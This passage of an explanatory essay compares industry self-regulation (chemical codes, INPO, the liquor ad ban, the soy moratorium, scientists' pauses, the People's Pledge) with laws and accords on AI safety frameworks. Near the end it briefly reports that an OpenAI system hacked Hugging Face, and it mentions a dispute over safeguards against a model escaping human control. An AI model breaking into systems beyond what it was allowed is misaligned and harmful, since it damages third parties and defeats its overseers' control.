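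A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has good reason to follow sensible advice about preventing one even without the threat of punishment. It gains much less from cutting emissions that drift over the neighbours. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up after the 2010 spill, credited Responsible Care's success to peer pressure and shared norms, an explanation that is easier to believe for accidents than for pollution.

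### Why weak performers joined

Dirty companies had several reasons to join a code that had never expelled anyone:

- Members all claimed to follow the same standards, which made it harder for outsiders to pick out the worst. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member could also point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.
- Companies with poor environmental management had the most to learn from the others.
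- Members got an easier time from government inspectors. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration carried out fewer planned inspections at members' facilities, and that these were possibly more lenient.
- A company that wanted the trade association's other services, such as lobbying, had to accept the code.

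The membership was dirtier than the rest of the industry from the beginning and stayed that way. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies left or that dirty ones rushed to join after 1990.

The association also had reasons not to expel anyone. An expelled company would keep polluting, and the public would still blame the chemical industry. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

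### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox suspected that a code needs "informed outsiders" who can check members and impose penalties. The association moved partly in that direction. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to get certification from outside auditors. King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a government report that gave the research some credit for the reform.

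Third-party certification doesn't seem to have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others, 821 in all, from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may still have had an effect too small or too slow to show up in these data.

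The most likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting pollution targets and reviews them every year, even if the targets are easy to meet. Certification made it easier to tell whether a company was following the code, but the code still required little and didn't specify what would happen to a member whose emissions stayed high.

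### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They feared that one more serious accident anywhere would destroy the industry. But a utility that ignored INPO could save money on training and maintenance, and avoid shutting a profitable reactor for repairs.

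The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described how it worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site, plus several weeks on preparation and review. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but not from the utility being inspected. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and told them every site's grade.

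| Grade | Share of sites | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations in front of the whole conference, and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | No special attention |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | Offers of help; for a 4, the chief executive had to explain on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | A shutdown |

Embarrassment was probably a stronger penalty here than in the chemical industry, because the executives saw an independent grade instead of each company's report on itself. The utilities also worried less about helping a competitor, since regulation limited competition between them.

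Poor grades also raised a site's premiums at the industry's own insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover. By law, reactor owners must also help pay for a major accident at anyone else's plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. The blogger Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring each other.

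INPO's last resort was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO kept its grades secret from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a history of the case. Austin, a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

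INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant the lowest grade, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met him and his deputy privately, INPO scheduled extra visits, and the grade rose slightly in late 1986. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that there had been video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone in it was asleep.

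The Deepwater Horizon commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. In his letter, Pate gives INPO less credit. The reports of sleeping operators came from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. They first complained to the company, and went to the NRC when nothing changed. By then, Peach Bottom had run for more than a year after getting INPO's lowest grade, so private pressure from peers had failed to fix or close the plant.

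INPO was much more effective after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. INPO formed an industry panel that criticised the recovery plan, and Pate asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities learned that INPO could end careers, although in this case it had been able to do so only because the plant was shut and the NRC controlled the restart.

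### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). Utility officials credit INPO for the improvement. They may be right, but every American utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had commercial reasons to keep reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

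INPO may soon face a harder test because the NRC is reducing its own inspections. In March 2026, the agency voted for changes that help cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in security inspections at 50 percent and mentions INPO as a separate contributor to the industry's safety. The NRC can still close a plant, so the threat behind INPO remains, but the agency will observe less directly and depend more on INPO and on employees willing to report their colleagues.

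### Liquor advertising in the United States

American distillers gave up advertising on radio in 1936 and on television in 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* reports that distillers offered the radio ban as a peace gesture when they were politically vulnerable. Beer and wine had a better reputation, so according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*, their makers saw no need to do the same.

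The distillers' ban on television advertising lasted 48 years, although their trade association had very little power to enforce it. The association's review board can only urge a company to change or withdraw an advertisement, according to the Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2018). A distiller that broke the ban could have won millions of new customers. But everyone would have noticed at once, and other distillers could have responded by advertising too, leaving them all with higher costs and perhaps few extra sales. A breach might also have provoked Congress into passing a law.

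Until the early 1980s, the broadcasters' code also ruled out liquor advertisements, so a distiller that wanted to break its own industry's ban would have struggled to find a major station to run its ads. The broadcasters abandoned their code after an antitrust lawsuit over other parts of it.

By the 1990s distillers were more worried about brewers than about each other. Spirits sales had been falling for 15 years. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $227.6 million on all advertising, according to distillers' association figures reported in the Los Angeles Times (1997). The ban bound nearly all distillers but no brewers, so it covered very little of a whiskey maker's competition once that included Budweiser.

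Seagram, one of the largest distillers, broke the ban gradually. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports that the company began in March 1996 with a whiskey commercial on cable during a little-watched equestrian event. In June it ran the same commercial on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas, which drew about 100 calls from consumers with mixed opinions. Seagram argued that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). Radio advertisements followed in October. The Minnesota Daily reported that the association dropped the ban for everyone on November 7, eight months after the first commercial.

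Seagram's complaint about brewers is fair, but it probably overstates how much the ban hurt distillers. Spirits had sold well for decades under the same ban, so the later decline must have had other causes too, such as higher taxes and changing tastes. Whatever the ban's real effect, once distillers believed they would do better if they all advertised than if none of them did, they were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma and had no reason to punish Seagram. The speed of the association's decision suggests that many members were glad of an excuse to advertise, though some may have felt they had to follow a large rival.

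Politicians had more influence over television networks than over the distillers, whose ban they could not save. Joe Kennedy, a Democratic congressman who had already introduced a bill to ban liquor advertisements on television, asked the broadcasting regulator to investigate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. President Clinton asked broadcasters to keep refusing the advertisements. Many local stations and cable channels accepted them anyway, but the national networks refused them for five more years.

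In December 2001 NBC became the first network to give in, but it dropped its plan to run liquor commercials the following March, before it had shown any product advertisements. *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that committees in both houses of Congress had told NBC to reconsider or explain itself at hearings. NBC's stations need government licences, so the network had good reason to avoid such hearings.

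### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006 a Greenpeace investigation linked soy from cleared Amazon rainforest to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's and other European customers pressured their suppliers, and that July the main soy traders in Brazil promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. The traders first made this promise for two years, then kept renewing it, and in 2016 made it indefinite.

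Brazil's Forest Code lets landowners in the Amazon clear part of their land, usually up to 20 percent, but the traders in the moratorium refused soy even from land cleared legally. A trader that broke the promise could have bought more soy, perhaps at a lower price, but it risked losing European customers and being named by Greenpeace, which helped run the scheme. Farmers had made no promise, but those who planted soy on newly cleared land could no longer sell to the companies that bought about 90 percent of the crop.

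Satellites made this possible. Brazil's space agency already mapped deforestation every year, and the moratorium's monitors checked those maps for soy fields, then gave the traders a list of farms to avoid. Although a farmer could hide the origin of the beans by selling them through a neighbour with a clean record, a large soy field was still visible by satellite.

Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium, compared with about 1 percent by 2014. Soy farming kept expanding, but onto old cattle pasture. Farmers were much more likely to break the Forest Code than the moratorium, because they could clear forest elsewhere on the same farm and still sell their soy.

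Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since the government was enforcing its forest laws more strictly at the time. And if soy farmers bought pasture, ranchers might have cleared new forest to replace it. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Food*, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate the moratorium's effect by comparing land that was suitable for soy with land that was not, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after 2006. They estimated that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in ten years, give or take 9,000.

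The moratorium probably lasted so long partly because soy farmers had so much pasture to expand onto. The traders could refuse soy from cleared forest and still buy more soy every year. They also softened the terms once by moving the cut-off date from 2006 to 2008, which forgave two years of clearing.

Farmers who had legally cleared land resented the moratorium, and they had allies in government. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law in 2024 to withdraw tax breaks from companies that joined agreements stricter than national law. In August 2025 officials at Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium because they considered it a possible cartel. Courts and the authority's tribunal delayed that order, but the tax law took effect in January 2026. The same month ABIOVE, the association that represents the largest traders, announced that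 it was leaving the moratorium.

The traders stood to lose tax breaks worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. The state had made the promise expensive to keep, as the Pentagon did for Anthropic, though the satellite monitoring still worked and customers in Europe still cared about forests. Each trader could still refuse soy from cleared land, but a farmer refused by one company could then more easily sell to another.

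The competition authority's complaint illustrates a legal risk for any code with real sanctions. The moratorium worked because competing companies agreed to shut out the same suppliers, which is also what a cartel of buyers does. Responsible Care faced much less legal risk because it hardly punished anyone. A government that wants industries to police themselves may therefore have to explicitly exempt them from competition law.

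### Two pauses by scientists

Scientists have twice agreed to stop their own experiments, and both times the pause seems to have held. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The committee feared that such bacteria could escape and infect people.

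About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the paused work on recombinant DNA, with safety precautions that depended on the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

There doesn't seem to be a known breach of the pause itself. A scientist who broke it could have been first to an important discovery, perhaps one worth a Nobel Prize. But scientists get credit only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. Journals could then have refused the paper, and the NIH could have refused the next grant. An AI company, by contrast, can make money from a model without revealing how it trained it.

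The temptation to break the rules grew once the technique had commercial uses. In 1977, San Francisco researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the incident became public only months later.

The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an altered virus could start a pandemic if it escaped or if someone copied the method. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

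The researchers gave up less than it might seem, because the pause covered only new experiments and both teams published their existing results while it lasted. A researcher who broke it could have got a few months' head start on the next paper, but few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. The NIH had funded both teams and could have stopped funding them. Everyone also expected the pause to end, so the researchers were postponing their work rather than losing it to a rival.

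When the pause ended, US-funded scientists still had to wait for new government rules, which came out the next month. Then in October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make flu and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. The funding pause lasted three years, and the scientists who depended on that money had no say in when it ended.

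## Penalties agreed in advance and penalties set by law

The chemical companies could ignore their code for years without paying anything. Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed on a penalty in advance when they ran against each other for the US Senate in Massachusetts in 2012. If an outside group's advertisement helped one of them, that candidate had to give half the advertisement's cost to a charity the other chose. AI companies have no such deal with each other, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws under which they can be fined for breaking some of their promises.

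### The People's Pledge

In 2010 American courts cleared the way for super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Brown and Warren couldn't stop these groups, but they could agree to pay a penalty when outside advertising helped them. Their "People's Pledge", published in full by the Massachusetts blog Blue Mass Group, covered television, radio and online advertising for or against either candidate, whether a super PAC or a national party committee paid for it. The candidate who benefited had three days to pay the penalty after finding out what the advertisement cost, how long it would run and who was behind it.

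The candidates also wrote jointly to outside groups, warning that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help". In a second letter, they asked television and radio stations to refuse the groups' advertisements, which the stations had no duty to run.

Brown paid twice in the first few months. In March his campaign gave $1,000 to an autism charity after a conservative group bought Google ads supporting him. Then the American Petroleum Institute, an oil lobby, ran ads urging voters to contact Brown about a plan to end oil and gas subsidies. ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* reports that the pledge did not explicitly cover these ads, because they didn't ask anyone to vote for him. Brown still paid $35,545, and he and Warren tightened the pledge by extending it to issue ads, whereas Anthropic and the Brazilian soy traders mostly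 loosened their terms when they changed them.

The campaign group Common Cause compared the Massachusetts race with three other close Senate contests that year, in Virginia, Ohio and Wisconsin. Outside groups accounted for about 9 percent of the money in Massachusetts and more than half in the other three, according to GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. In Massachusetts, 36 percent of television advertisements were negative, compared with about 80 percent or more in the others.

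Common Cause supports such pledges, and three states are a small comparison group. The change in advertising after the signing is better evidence. Roll Call's *Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From People’s Pledge* reports that outside groups, particularly the League of Conservation Voters, were attacking Brown heavily in advertisements until he signed the pledge, and that the advertisements then stopped.

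More than $7 million of outside money still reached the race, since each of the four contests cost over $80 million and outside money made up 9 percent of this one. Yet Brown later said the advertisements he paid for had cost only about $100,000, according to HuffPost. Groups presumably spent some of the remaining money before January 2012, and much of it probably went on letters, phone calls and canvassing, which the pledge did not cover.

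### Was half the cost enough?

Suppose a dollar of outside advertising is worth $b$ dollars of campaign money to the candidate it helps. After paying 50 cents to charity, the candidate gains $b - 0.50$ dollars, so a breach still benefits the candidate whenever $b$ is above 0.50. The table applies this to the oil lobby's advertisements, which must have cost $71,090 if Brown paid half.

| Value of $1 of outside advertising ($b$) | Value to Brown | Fine | Net effect |
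|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $28,436 | $35,545 | −$7,109 |
| 0.50 | $35,545 | $35,545 | 0 |
| 0.80 | $56,872 | $35,545 | +$21,327 |
| 1.00 | $71,090 | $35,545 | +$35,545 |

Nobody knows what $b$ was, but it was probably below 1, because a candidate can't choose what an outside group says. American stations must also offer candidates their lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election, while outside groups pay whatever the station charges. A group that pays twice as much for the same slot gets half the airtime per dollar. But a candidate doesn't have to take the blame for an outside group's attack. Democrats told Roll Call that Brown's popularity suffered because he had to put his own name to attacks on Warren. So $b$ could easily have been above 0.50, and the fine alone may not explain why the pledge held.

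Outside groups could also spend their money elsewhere. If $b$ was 0.80 in every close race, a conservative group's dollar was worth 80 cents to the Republican in Virginia but only 30 cents to Brown. The group would have had to value Brown's seat more than two and a half times as highly to prefer Massachusetts. This probably made the 50 percent fine a much stronger deterrent than it looks from the candidate's side, but the added deterrence depends on most other races having no pledge.

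The fine also made the candidates' request believable. Many politicians condemn outside spending while hoping it continues, and the law bars them from coordinating with the groups in private. A campaign that will lose money over every outside advertisement has a better reason to want the advertisements to stop.

Publicity probably mattered mainly as a deterrent to refusing to pay, since paying was not very embarrassing. Brown delivered the larger cheque in person on World Autism Awareness Day and said he was "very pleased" to support the charity's work.

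Above all, both candidates liked the deal. Brown escaped the attacks that were hurting him, and Warren had time to introduce herself to voters before anyone else could shape their opinion of her. A Republican consultant also told Roll Call that the agreement worked only because the two were about evenly matched financially.

The pledge survived advertisements by at least two outside groups, although one reader of Blue Mass Group had predicted that the first would open "the floodgates". Under the grim trigger of the repeated game, either advertisement would have ended cooperation for good. Here a fixed fine settled each case, so neither candidate had to decide whether to abandon the whole agreement.

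### What critics objected to

Wachob wrote *The People's Pledge Gimmick* for the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that campaigns for free political speech. He argues that such pledges silence independent speakers, so voters learn less. He also warns that a candidate's enemies can pose as supporters. Because a pledge rarely affects both sides equally, he thinks candidates often propose one as a stunt.

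The first objection is partly right. The groups could still advertise, but the candidates were deliberately discouraging them, and some of that advertising would have contained fair criticism. The objection matters much less for a pledge limited to deepfakes, since voters learn little from words a candidate never said.

The second is a serious flaw in the design. An opponent of Brown could have spent $100,000 on advertisements praising his least popular positions. Brown would have lost votes and also owed $50,000. In repeated-game terms, an opponent could pay to create a false alarm. This doesn't seem to have happened in 2012, but two candidates who trusted each other less would need someone neutral to decide which advertisements count.

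### Gomez refuses, and then Brown does

In 2013 Massachusetts held a special election for another Senate seat. The Democrat, Ed Markey, challenged the Republican, Gabriel Gomez, to sign the pledge. Gomez refused, saying the only pledge he would take was his oath as a naval officer. He had about $500,000 in cash against Markey's $4.6 million. Jeff Berry, a political scientist at Tufts University, told GBH that Gomez needed a lot of money very quickly and that outside groups could provide it.

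In February 2014, Brown told students at Cornell University that the pledge had worked and had been his idea. The next month, as he prepared to run for the Senate in New Hampshire, he opposed signing the same pledge with the Democratic incumbent, Jeanne Shaheen. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, had by then spent about $700,000 attacking her. New Hampshire Republicans called Shaheen hypocritical, perhaps fairly, for offering the pledge while raising money for outside allies. But the biggest change since 2012 was that outside groups were now helping Brown instead of hurting him.

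Other candidates rarely agreed either. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counts proposals in 18 races that year, up from two in 2012, after campaigners wrote to candidates in more than 100 races. Public Citizen credits the pledge with an "almost perfect track record" where both sides sign, but that record covers only a few contests in which both sides wanted a deal. According to Wachob, the race between Brown and Warren was still the only general election for Congress with a joint pledge as of 2015, and the other agreements came in primaries and state races.

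A similar fine could fill one gap in the parties' pledges on deepfakes, since outside groups paid for many of the deepfakes in the 2026 midterms. Half the cost is a meaningful sum for a television campaign but almost nothing for a fake video made in an afternoon and posted for free, so a fixed amount per video would work better. It would still do little about bots, because under the 2012 text nobody owes anything until the candidates find out who was behind the advertisement.

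### A panel of rivals in Vienna

Parties in Vienna drew up a fairness agreement for the city's 2025 election. The text, which the liberal party NEOS published, has signature lines for nine parties and lists. It rules out making or spreading AI images, video or sound that are false, misleading or disparaging. The word "disparaging" makes this broader than the German deepfake clause, so an openly artificial cartoon of the mayor as a sleeping cat might break the agreement.

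A panel with one representative from each signatory can hear complaints, but only a signatory can make one. The agreement sets no penalty or deadline for a decision and doesn't require the panel to publish anything. It is unclear whether the panel ever ruled on a complaint. Nuclear inspectors in the United States came from companies other than the one they were inspecting, but the Vienna panel includes the accused party, along with rivals who would gain from finding it guilty during a campaign.

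The agreement does deal sensibly with supporters. The parties admit they can't fully control what their members and sympathisers post, but promise to use every legal means to get offending material removed once they know about it.

In the same document, the parties also promise to obey the legal limit of €5 million on campaign spending. The law requires each party to publish its campaign costs and have an independent auditor check them, and the city's audit office publishes the results. The promise on AI has no comparable system of disclosure and checks.

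### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company's public promise can have legal force even if no law required it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

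Suppose a company advertises that it never sells facial recognition to the police, but secretly does so. Selling to the police is legal, but the advertisement is false, and some customers may have chosen the company because of it.

The FTC has already used this approach against a company that claimed to follow an industry code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies that it had placed in Apple's Safari browser after telling users it wouldn't. One of the FTC's charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising association's voluntary code.

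Deception law has several weaknesses as a way to enforce restraint pledges:

- The promise has to be definite, and most of those in the election deepfake accord were not.
- The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order, and the large fines come if the company violates that order. The payment by Google was for violating an earlier one.
- A company can usually withdraw a promise openly. The FTC has objected when a company applied a new privacy policy to data that customers had handed over under the old one. But few customers gave Anthropic anything in return for its promise to pause.
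- Consumer law covers business, so it doesn't help a voter whose candidate breaks a pledge on bots.

In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI, testing how far the state's own law reaches. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

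California had been investigating after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena for more information at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and other developers at about the same time.

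California's consumer laws allow fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court might count each misled customer as a separate violation. A million misled customers would make the maximum $2.5 billion, though courts usually award far less. The case is a few weeks old, and OpenAI may well win it.

### Laws on safety frameworks

Three newer laws deal directly with frontier safety frameworks. Williams and Freund note that all three build on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

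| Law | Main duty | Largest fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

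Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The National Law Review notes that a company can also be fined for materially false statements about its compliance, and that only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation. People who were harmed have to sue under another law, as in a class action over the Hugging Face incident, which relies on California's computer fraud law.

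SB 53 should also make breaches easier to detect, because it protects employees who report them. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves, according to the law firm Steptoe. Outsiders learned about the Soviet germ programme and the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom mainly from insiders, so these protections may be the most useful part of the law.

The state fines are small for companies this large. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum of 3 percent equals about 11 days of revenue, which is much harder to ignore. New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the state reduced them before the law took effect.

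In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model escaping human control. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Loose wording can therefore help a company defend itself in court, much as it does in public.

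No one seems to have been fined under SB 53 or the EU rules by early December, though the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

### Can a company be bound by a text it may rewrite?

SB 53 binds a company to its framework only while that framework is in force. The company may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law requires the company to choose its own standard on certain subjects and follow it, but California doesn't decide how safe a model has to be.

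Under SB 53, a company whose model fails the company's own test can't legally ignore the test and release the model. But it can replace the test with an easier one, release the model and publish an explanation. The law therefore penalises hidden breaches but imposes almost no penalty for rewriting a promise. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because the attorney general could enforce every detail they add.

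The legal duty might not apply to a company's best-known promises. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic could therefore drop the pause promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing the document that California enforces.

This is still more than a voluntary pledge provides. A company that has to give reasons each time it weakens its commitments can't quietly drop one, and a false claim about compliance now carries a specific penalty. The election deepfake accord required no such explanations and set no such penalty.

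The European rules go further, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, not from the company's own framework. A developer that weakened its framework too much could follow it fully and still break the law. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

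That chapter contains a commitment close to Anthropic's old promise to pause. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. Companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. Anthropic withdrew its general duty to pause in February 2026 but remained signed up to a similar one in Europe. How much that duty means depends on how willing the AI Office is to challenge a company's judgement about its own risks.

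The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories agreed to adopt internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing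 some of this or had promised it before.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and a government task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, since existing staff could become the "team" |
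| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Hardly, because a company that merely aimed to meet has complied |

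The last column is an interpretation. The dates are an improvement, particularly those for the auditor and the plan, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name and its plan. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any model.

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The chemical industry's disappointing experience with outside auditors supports this objection.

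A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the FTC, which would be the natural agency to act on a false claim of compliance.

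A company could still face a deception case if it announced it had hired an auditor when it hadn't, but probably not if it openly admitted being late. The government is also a large customer, and its treatment of Anthropic showed that it will use its buying power against a company that displeases it. But penalties that depend on the president's mood are hard to predict, and companies might incur them for reasons unrelated to safety.

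The threat of a law is weaker than it was for the nuclear utilities, whose regulator could close a plant. The accord raises the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time", but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, according to Duball, and Congress is deadlocked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and it could become one if the auditors' reports eventually give Congress or the states a basis for legislation.

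### Where courts have blocked laws on election deepfakes

States that want to replace the parties' pledges on deepfakes with laws face a constitutional problem. In 2024 California banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and a second law required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice, sued.

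A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 because it violated freedom of speech. He also threw out the requirements for platforms because a federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kohls also challenged a similar ban in Minnesota, but a federal appeals court refused in 2025 to suspend it, on procedural grounds and without deciding whether it was constitutional.

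Some deepfake laws could still survive these rulings. A narrow requirement to label AI content has a better chance than a ban, and a law against faking a candidate's words to deceive voters about how to vote would have a better chance still. But the rulings suggest that American states can't simply turn the German parties' promise never to fake a rival's words into a law for everyone.

Candidates can make that promise themselves, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private agreements. Courts may even be able to enforce it. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised to keep a campaign adviser's name secret and then printed it, and the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect them from paying damages. If two candidates signed a contract to pay $100,000 for every deepfake one made of the other, the candidate depicted might therefore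 be able to collect, even in a state that couldn't ban the deepfakes. A judge might still be reluctant to intervene in a campaign, so the candidates would be wise to deposit the money with a neutral third party before the first advertisement runs.
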